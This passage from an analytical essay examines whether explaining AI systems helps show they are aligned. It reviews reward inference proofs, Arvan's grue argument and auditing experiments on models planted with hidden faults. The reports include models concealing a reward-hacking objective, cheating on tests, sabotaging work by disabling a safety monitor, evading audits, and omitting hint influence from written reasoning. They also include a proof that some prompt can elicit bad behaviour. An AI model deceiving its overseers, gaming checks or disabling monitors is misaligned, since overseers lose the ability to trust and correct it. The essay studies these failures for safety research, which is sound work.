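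If this argument is sound, AlphaFold was never aligned. The first premise has some support. Baum thinks ethical alignment covers why a system acts as well as what it does, and Gabriel notes that some moral theories require an agent to test its own reasons. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere make a similar distinction in *Nature* between *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a morally competent system would take the party into account but ignore whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

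May and his co-authors give a practical reason to care whether a model understands moral questions. Its training data may include the standard moral test questions and people's answers to them from the internet, so it could perform well without understanding them. Models have also given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether researchers asked for a short free response or offered multiple choices. They conclude that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing reliably at scale.

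That is a good reason to look for competence, but it doesn't show that competence is part of what "aligned" means. In this argument, having the right reasons is evidence that a system will behave well in future. Whether alignment also requires those reasons depends on what people wanted from the system. The bank cared how its network reached its scores, but AlphaFold's users could reasonably want the right protein shape without caring why the network produced it.

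Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, show what a system with identifiable reasons might look like. Their agent has to carry a package over a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person in. It has two rules:

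- Rule 1: if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- Rule 2: if a person is drowning, rescue them. This rule takes priority over rule 1.

Suppose that one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the way. Both rules apply, but the agent can't both wait and carry out a rescue. Write B for "a person is on the bridge", D for "a person is drowning", W for waiting and R for rescuing. The agent then has

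B, D, not (W and R), B → W, D → R.

The agent can't both rescue and wait, so rule 2, which has priority, defeats rule 1. Only the duty to rescue remains, and a filter that Baum and colleagues call a moral shield removes every action that wouldn't begin a rescue. They don't insist that this is the right answer to the dilemma. If a human judge thinks it is wrong, the judge tells the agent what it should have done and why, and an algorithm revises the rules. The paper describes the design and leaves testing it to future work.

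An agent trained instead with a penalty for each person who drowns might make exactly the same moves. But Baum and colleagues object that it would rely only on its estimates of future reward, so its actions would lack an explicable justification. They call an action externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it overall, and internally justified if the reasons the agent *has* favour it. An agent that pulled out a drowning swimmer only because he was blocking its route would be justified externally but not internally.

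The shielded agent is easy to explain, but it is less clear that it acts for the right reasons. The part that learned from rewards still aims only to deliver the package, and a separate set of rules stops it from doing so at the wrong moment. Someone who agrees with Christiano that a secure box differs from good preferences might call the shield a very well-reasoned box. Others will count the rules as part of the agent, much as a person's principles are part of the person.

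The second premise is weaker, because an agent can have a reason that no one can state. An experienced nurse may move a patient to intensive care because of real signs of deterioration that neither she nor her colleagues could list. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses an account of reasons from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that allows for this. On their account, an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. The account doesn't require the agent to report anything.

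Researchers can look for a system's reasons without asking the system to give them. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes increasing what an agent must give up to help another and seeing whether it still helps. Someone who helps because it is right should be less deterred by the sacrifice than when nothing moral is at stake. The experimenters tested whether a trained "tall" agent would keep helping a "short" one as the sacrifice grew. But an agent that carries on regardless may simply be inflexible, so they would also have to remove the short agent and see whether the tall one was then more easily deterred. They did not run this second test. They doubt that the tall agent would be more easily deterred, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' morality.

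Conversely, a system can state reasons that it doesn't act on. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar treat understanding moral reasons and acting on them as separate abilities, and say that language models are far better at understanding them. They reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers asked models for verdicts, and 33 (48%) also asked for justifications. Only 23 tested whether models could identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and by the reviewers' count only one required a model to extract those features from a raw stream of information. In the rest, whoever wrote the question had already done much of the extraction.

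*Follow the Norm* (2026) points to a similar gap when models act as agents. A model that states a norm correctly when asked about it may treat that norm as just another factor when working out how to complete a task. An assistant could explain well to Peter why bribery is wrong and then bribe the restaurant because it was unlikely to be caught.

So the argument does not prove that people can explain every aligned system. It does show that, where people want a system to act for certain reasons, the system is aligned only if there is a true explanation of its behaviour in terms of those reasons, whether or not anyone knows it.

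### Wanting an explanation

The last argument is the simplest, and needs no theory of goals or reasons:

1. A system is fully aligned with people only if it does what they want.
2. People want it to give them an explanation.
3. So a system that gives them no explanation is not fully aligned with them.

Taken literally, the second premise is true of some people on some occasions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a way to decide when it should count. It proposes that when a system serves one person in a particular task or role, developers should align it with the standards for that task or role instead of the person's preferences or the whole of morality. A mathematics tutor who supplies only answers is a bad tutor, even if the pupils prefer this. Nobody expects a spam filter to explain each removal at length. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper's standard is the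 ideal of a good assistant, which presumably includes explaining some things and not explaining others at length.

Lending is a harder case. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, but the scoring network doesn't have to supply them alone. The bank can attach an explainer or have its staff investigate. If "the system" means the network, it may be aligned with everything the bank wanted from it even though the explanation comes from elsewhere. But a bank's whole process for deciding on loans, if that is what "the system" means, is misaligned with the law when it produces no reasons.

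Even where the second premise holds, explanation is only one of many things people want from AI systems, along with low cost and quick answers. By the same reasoning, a system that takes an hour to reply is not fully aligned, and making computers faster is part of solving the alignment problem. One could accept these conclusions, but explanation would then be no more closely connected with alignment than speed is.

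Wishes can also conflict. A bank may want to tell honest applicants exactly which entries counted against them without telling fraudsters which entries to change. Baum thinks it may even be logically impossible for a system to be aligned with every legitimate standard at once, because meeting some could rule out meeting others. If so, a system might have to give a less complete explanation to be better aligned overall.

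This reply limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. If people want an explanation from the system itself and it can't give one, it has failed them in that respect, however good its decisions are. For a tutor, that failure may be serious enough to make it the wrong system. Although alignment can depend on explainability in this way, explainability doesn't depend on alignment, since a fully explained system such as the re-arrest list can still be misaligned.

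If explaining is one of the things people want a system to do, as this argument holds, then a system can be misaligned in how it explains. Developers who reward a model for explanations that users like are training it on a proxy, because people want true explanations but can easily judge only whether they are convincing. A lending system trained this way might write clear, courteous refusal letters that satisfy nearly every applicant but give reasons that have nothing to do with their scores.

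## What proofs show about reading a system's goals

If people could always work out a system's goal by watching what it does, they could tell whether it was aligned without looking inside it. Several proofs address whether this is possible, and most show that the same behaviour fits more than one goal. How worrying that is depends on what each proof assumes.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and training finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the agent acts optimally and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows its whole policy, meaning what it does in every situation. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found a large set of reward functions for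 which the same policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, the set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every action is then equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do, and neither does adding a potential-based term of the kind that would have stopped the boat from circling. Other ambiguities matter a great deal. In the maze with the red doors, a reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things make the same behaviour optimal.

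Watching the agent in another maze is the obvious remedy, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that a version of it works. Their agents get a bonus for varying their actions, so they choose better actions more often but not always, and how often they choose each action shows how strongly they prefer it to the others. Observers can then recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching agents pursue it either in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates for later rewards. The proof assumes that the reward stays the same throughout and that observers know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

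### Agents that make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that observers know how the agent chooses. They are mainly interested in people, whose preferences an AI system might try to learn, but the mathematics covers other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy π:

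p(R) = π.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's policy π completely and wants to find its reward function R. The planner, which turns R into π, contains all the agent's skill and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π for every reward function always works. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

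More observation can't help, since π already covers every situation in the model. One might instead prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. But three rather silly pairs fit any policy:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else;
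- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Each of these pairs takes little more code than the policy π itself, and no pair that produces π can be much shorter than that. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and reward R fit the policy, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. The extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so an agent that wants R is about as simple as one that wants the opposite and systematically acts against that goal.

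These results depend on using a programming language in which operations like negation are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones. They conclude that because people do manage to read each other's goals, and often agree, people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from observation alone.

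The theorem threatens alignment less than it seems to, because it assumes the observer knows the system's entire policy. A bank that knew its network's entire policy would know the score of every possible applicant, and could check whether those were the scores it wanted. It could therefore know whether the network would *do* what the bank intended. It could not deduce what the network was *trying* to do, so the theorem is mainly a problem for people who define alignment as Christiano does.

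An appendix suggests how looking inside a system might help reveal its goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. She loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a program, an observer could read whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above 0.5, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below 0.5.

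Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning does represent her chance of winning. Like Lewis's interpreter of Karl, the observer needs a theory of what internal states mean as well as a complete record of them. In practice, an observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, though judging a person this way already assumes a lot about how people pursue what they want.

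### A hundred tests and one look inside

Nobody has the complete policy of a language model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new assistant has a bad goal. The good goal and the bad one lead to the same actions in all 100 situations that the developer tests, and to different actions in the next. The assistant passes every test. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad | passes) = (0.10 × 1) / (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.10.

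The assistant was certain to pass the tests with either goal, so the probability stays at 10% and would stay there after a thousand more tests of the same kind.

Now suppose the developer has a way of reading the assistant's internals that flags 90% of systems with the bad goal and 5% of systems with the good one. Among 1,000 systems like this one, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
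|---|---|---|---|
| Bad goal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good goal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If the reading flags the assistant, the probability of a bad goal rises to 90/135, or about 67%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 10/865, or about 1%. A flag is far from conclusive, since a third of flagged systems are fine. But the developer still learns something from the reading that the tests could not reveal.

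Behaviour under test is useless as evidence only if a bad system would never misbehave in the tests, as the example assumes. If a bad system had a 1% chance of misbehaving in each test, it would pass all 100 only about 37% of the time, and a clean record would lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the system is bad from 10% to about 4%.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, no finite amount of behaviour from such evaluations can establish that it is aligned. The theorem doesn't rule out evidence from situations that the model can't distinguish from real use. The paper also presents a deliberately altered version of Llama-3, an openly available language model, that was indistinguishable from an aligned model under standard audits but followed a different policy elsewhere. This example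 shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find that behaviour can sometimes settle what an agent will do somewhere new. They assume that the agent is competent, chooses whatever its internal model of the world rates best, and has correctly learned what its actions do in the training environment. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for three patients in five and treatment B for two in five. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Two models of the disease fit the training data exactly:

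| Patients taking the second drug | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| If the system has learned one model | 80% | 20% |
| If it has learned the other | 40% | 80% |

Observers know that the system is trying to help patients in both cases, but they can't predict what it will prescribe because they don't know what it believes. So even a correct account of a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour.

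What observers can do is calculate limits. In this example, the advantage that the system sees in A over B must be at least

P(healthy blood pressure and success with A) + P(healthy blood pressure and failure with B) − 1,

where both probabilities come from training. That is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the system might prefer B. If the probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage would have been at least 0.4, and observers could have been certain that the system would not choose B. Behaviour tends to settle more when the new conditions were already common in training.

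Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Their guarantees require the system to be pursuing a quantity that observers can measure, such as its training reward, and people don't know whether a deceptively aligned system is doing that.

### Arvan's argument from grue

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks the situation is much worse. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he argues that alignment researchers are attempting the impossible. In outline:

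1. To know that a language model is aligned, researchers must know which function it has learned, including what it would do in conditions it has never met.
2. All their evidence, whether from tests or from the model's internals, comes from conditions it has met.
3. For every aligned function that fits this evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it equally well.
4. So researchers can never reliably tell that a model is aligned.

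Arvan compares a model that tells people the truth with one that tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lies. Both models fit the same data until that moment. That date has passed, but the example works equally well with a later one. If he is right, interpretation is no more reliable than testing, and explaining a system can't help anyone know that it is aligned.

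The third step draws on three older philosophical problems. One is the underdetermination of theory by evidence, in which incompatible theories fit all the observations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) agrees that this problem "pervades interpretability" and argues that only further assumptions can decide between such theories.

Another is Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future time or blue after it. Every emerald found so far supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things, which may be an accident of history.

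The last is the rule-following paradox, which Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If someone has only added numbers below 57, her answers so far fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic argues that nothing about her, including what went on in her mind, settles which of the two she meant.

The argument may prove too much. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) stresses that the riddle is about science in general, not just odd colour words. If it made knowledge of AI systems impossible, nobody could know that aspirin will relieve pain next year either. Arvan's own remedy would fail too. He proposes to control AI systems as societies control people, through police, military and social incentives. But "obeys while deterred" and "obeys while deterred until 2030" fit the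 same evidence. If past experience is a good enough reason to rely on deterrence, it must also give researchers some reason for their conclusions about AI systems.

Arvan also concludes that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because misaligned functions are so much more numerous. This doesn't follow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a model will always tell the truth, a 5% chance that it will start lying on day one, 2.5% on day two, 1.25% on day three, and so on. The model could turn out to be a liar in infinitely many ways, but their probabilities add up to only 10%. After ten truthful days, that falls to about 0.01%. Different starting probabilities would give a different answer, but nobody can get them just by counting functions.

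Simplicity may supply some of them. "Tells the truth" is shorter than the same rule with a date attached, though Goodman replied that this depends on the language. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains this with the word "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green after it. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green emeralds are the complicated ones, because they are grue until the date and bleen afterwards. For a neural network, the relevant kind of simplicity is how easily training builds a function, which researchers can study. Training probably doesn't favour arbitrary dates. But simplicity doesn't help in the maze, where "go to red things" is no more complicated than "go to doors".

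Knowledge of how the model was trained is a better answer. A language model normally gets the date from its input, so to start lying on a certain day it would need an internal mechanism that responds to that date. Developers would not expect one unless something in training had encouraged it. They can also enter a later date and see what the model does, whereas an emerald cannot be tested this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can compute a network's output for any input and intervene anywhere inside it. This also weakens the comparison with Kripke's case, because the weights determine what the network computes, even if nobody can summarise it.

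This answer weakens the case for evidential independence, since a developer who trusts a model because of how it was trained is relying on an explanation of the model. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes the way a model generalises, and concedes that people may never understand this well enough for safety. The forum post *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to sweeping objections by saying that if a safety technique rests on unproven assumptions but happens to work, "that's still a win". The technique would have worked, but the developers wouldn't know that the model was aligned.

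Part of Arvan's case survives these objections. A system with a goal of its own might have a reason to wait before acting on it, like the robot on the grid, whereas an emerald has no reason to turn blue. Arvan notes that models can recognise tests, that hiding a misaligned goal can be the best way to achieve it, and that no safety test has given a model real power over humanity. These are good reasons to worry about capable language models in particular. They don't depend on grue, and evidence could support or undermine them.

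### Whether explanations are unique

A system's internals can have more than one interpretation, just as its behaviour can, although Alice's program suggested that examining the internals might resolve the ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A mechanistic explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and which neurons carry them out.

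In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it, changing the neurons' states to check whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each.

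The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but selecting for simplicity still left more than one interpretation.

These are counterexamples from toy networks, and large language models could be different. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the question in pre-trained language models and cites work by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task, all of them faithful. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove more generally that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complicated mappings between the two. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only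 linear mappings, but then their explanations depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network nevertheless has one ideal explanation, which matches its internal steps as well as its outputs. This is compatible with what Méloux and colleagues found, because there may be one correct explanation of a network even though thousands of others pass the current tests.

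How much this matters for alignment depends on what the explanations differ on. In every interpretation, the XOR network computes XOR. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's network uses neighbourhood doesn't need a unique list of the neurons involved, as long as every acceptable explanation gives the same answer. It would be much more serious if the explanations differed on a system's goal. Even then, a reading can be useful without being a unique or complete explanation, as in the worked example, where it only had to flag bad systems more often than good ones.

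### Rare behaviour and the prompts that produce it

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove something about alignment itself. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and treat a language model as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Let γ be a negative number that the average score of P₋ never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The theorem is that if α is above zero, then for any ε > 0 some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most about

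(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences, where β measures how different the two components are. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β sentences to this length. Training that makes unwanted behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves a prompt that brings it back.

The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed, that the bad component stays bad under every prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues call the mixture one way to model a language model and leave open how closely real models resemble it. They could not extract the true components for their experiments, so they used specially trained models as stand-ins. They also suggest that limiting prompt length might offer some protection.

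If a real model fits these assumptions, it could average close to +1 in ordinary tests and still score badly after some prompt that nobody has tried. An explanation could reveal the bad component, but the prompt would still work just as well, so a fully explained model could remain misaligned under it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a different limit, on how much any training method can achieve with a given base model and reward. That limit assumes an ideal reward model, so it doesn't address how to find a reward that matches what people want.

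### Certainty and error rates

A proof that some misaligned system would pass every test rules out certainty based on those tests alone. It does not estimate how often training produces such a system, and it would be equally sound if one system in ten were like that or one in ten billion. In the worked example, mathematics explains why the tests leave the probability at 10%, but the 10% itself and the reading's rates of 90% and 5% can't be derived mathematically.

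Those rates determine whether the reading is worth using. If it flagged 20% of good systems instead of 5%, a flag would raise the probability of a bad goal only to about 33%. To measure the rates, researchers need systems whose goals they already know, usually because they put the goals there themselves.

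## Experiments on whether explanation finds and corrects misalignment

In an auditing experiment, people or programs search a model for a planted fault without knowing what it is. If explanation tools make these auditors more successful, alignment and explainability are not independent in practice. The same is true if explanations help developers remove a fault they have already found, though fewer experiments have tested this.

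### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A chatbot can get high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of helping anyone. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do this and to conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model. Three teams found the hidden objective.

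Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 in three stages:

1. The model read artificial documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places, and country populations in brackets.
2. It saw pairs of answers and learned to prefer the ones that exploited more of the flaws.
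3. Another model questioned it about its aims, and it learned to prefer answers that gave nothing away.

The researchers left five flaws out of the second stage, so the model had seen descriptions of them but had not practiced exploiting them. It still exploited them, which is fairly good evidence that it had learned a general objective, something like "do whatever the reward model rates highly", and not just a list of habits.

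After the third stage, the model almost never revealed this objective under questioning, even when the questioner already knew it. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods. They had the model write the user's next message, and they had it continue a passage about an assistant that behaves strangely. Both methods failed in the replication, although in the original experiment they had revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

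They then looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Naseem (2026) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the patterns of activity for different concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time, so each feature tends to match a single concept.

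One feature was active when the model added a film recommendation, wrote a needless decimal place, or encouraged the user to vote. It was also active on the planted documents. The feature is a clue because these habits have nothing obvious in common to someone reading the answers. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers who noticed the feature already knew what they had planted. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

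### The same auditor with different tools

Four teams is a small sample, and a team can't search the same model again once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, including agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

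The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool and ended each attempt with ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
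| Many prompts for the model to write the user's side | No | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Results from an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that inspect a model's internals did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly not to confess it. On these models, five such tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

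The averages conceal large differences between cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8 of 16. With a tool that used only the model's outputs, it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder gave a relevant clue, competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Adjusting models towards honesty made the audits less successful because the adjusted models often produced false confessions, which the auditor wasted time on.

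This is close to the controlled experiment that could refute practical independence. Some tools helped a good deal on particular models, which counts against independence, as does a tool that lowers the success rate by 13 percentage points. But the experiment tested only whether the auditor could find a fault, not whether anyone could repair it.

It also gives weak support to the idea that auditors need to look inside the model. The best tools worked from inputs and outputs, which makes them behavioural interpretability in Chalmers's sense, though many people would call them tests. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better auditors may make better use of the same tools.

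### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a fault, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor identifies the right fault, but not how often it would report a fault in a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

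The tester's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but averaging obscured it because all five models were somewhat erratic. The human found the sabotage by reading the worst conversations. In one, the model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and did so by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing. In another, the model's written reasoning mentioned its hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

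Two innocent models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would still flag neither of these two a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also were not trained to hide from auditors, which Treutlein and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their work.

### Explanations of a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

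*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of mistake with neural networks. It gives BERT, an older language model, random weights and feeds it 300 sentences from film reviews. Although this network has learned nothing, some patterns in its activity correlate with whether a review is positive. A probe, the kind of small classifier that read the Othello board, can partly tell positive reviews from negative ones.

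A correction for multiple comparisons removes the chance correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss. The probe plausibly succeeds because even random weights preserve some information about the input words. "Wonderful" and "dreadful" start as different numbers and remain different in the output, so the probe can learn which is which. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

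Earlier research found similar problems with many other methods. Heatmaps over images can look as convincing for a network with randomised weights as for a trained one, and sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 randomised copies, the probability that this happened by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5%. For probes, this test eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the others look much smaller.

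An auditor looking for a bad goal needs this check, because a tool that finds "deception" in a network with random weights will also find it in honest models. The paper describes passing the check as a low bar. Passing can show that a tool detects something the model has learned, but the tool could still mistake one learned thing for another. For example, a model trained on a lot of crime fiction will represent deception even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, and the tool could mistake that representation for an intention to deceive.

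Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have also reported negative results with sparse autoencoders, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda, describes his team's move to a more pragmatic approach. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of research from 2026, is more positive about a newer tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. It describes the tool as useful in audits for suggesting hypotheses, provided that auditors check them independently. It seems sensible to treat the older tools the same way. For example, a feature related to AI governance gives an auditor reason to test whether the model is biased against regulation, but doesn't prove that it is.

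### Why planted faults may be easier to find

Most of these results come from models that researchers had deliberately given flaws through a short course of extra training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that such training can leave obvious marks. The paper covers 33 models: some trained to hold false beliefs, some to give bad advice, one to express a love of cats, and some to conceal a secret word.

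Their method compares a model's internal activity before and after the extra training, using the first few words of unrelated web pages. The average difference still relates to the planted subject. When they added an amplified version of this difference to the internal activity of a model with false beliefs about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started writing about methods of baking cakes.

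An automated auditor with access to these differences identified the general nature of the extra training in 91% of the models. Without them, it did so in only 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts instead of 5. Examining the models' internals helped a lot here, but it usually didn't in AuditBench. One likely reason is that the auditor could compare each model with an earlier version that did not have the fault.

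Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions with a constant slight bias toward baking. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the marks faded so much that the auditor's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower, roughly the grade for naming the right subject. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no marks.

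A natural fault is more likely to resemble the second kind of case. It may come from millions of varied examples with no common subject, and it may have no neat description. There may also be no earlier version of the model without it. AuditBench could mark a guess as right or wrong because somebody had written down the answer, and the auditor knew there was one to find. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows whether the model has one fault, several or none.

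Planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because researchers often train the model to deny them. A chatbot that picked up a bad habit by accident may show it to anyone who asks the right question. Auditors might therefore do better on natural faults than these success rates suggest. The rates are better evidence for comparing tools, although the ranking changes with how researchers planted the fault.

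### What written reasoning leaves out

Most users and developers will never see a model's internal features, but they can often read its written reasoning. If this reasoning reliably matched what produced the answer, reading it would be an easy way to get faithful explanations.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that the user favours a certain answer. If a model changed its answer because of the hint, a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

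Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each answered 498 questions, with and without six kinds of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. Individual models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of these cases. A model's training mattered more than its size. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn that a hint affected it.

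These percentages are inexact because they depend on how cases are classified. Young found in other work that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates can also vary with the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones.

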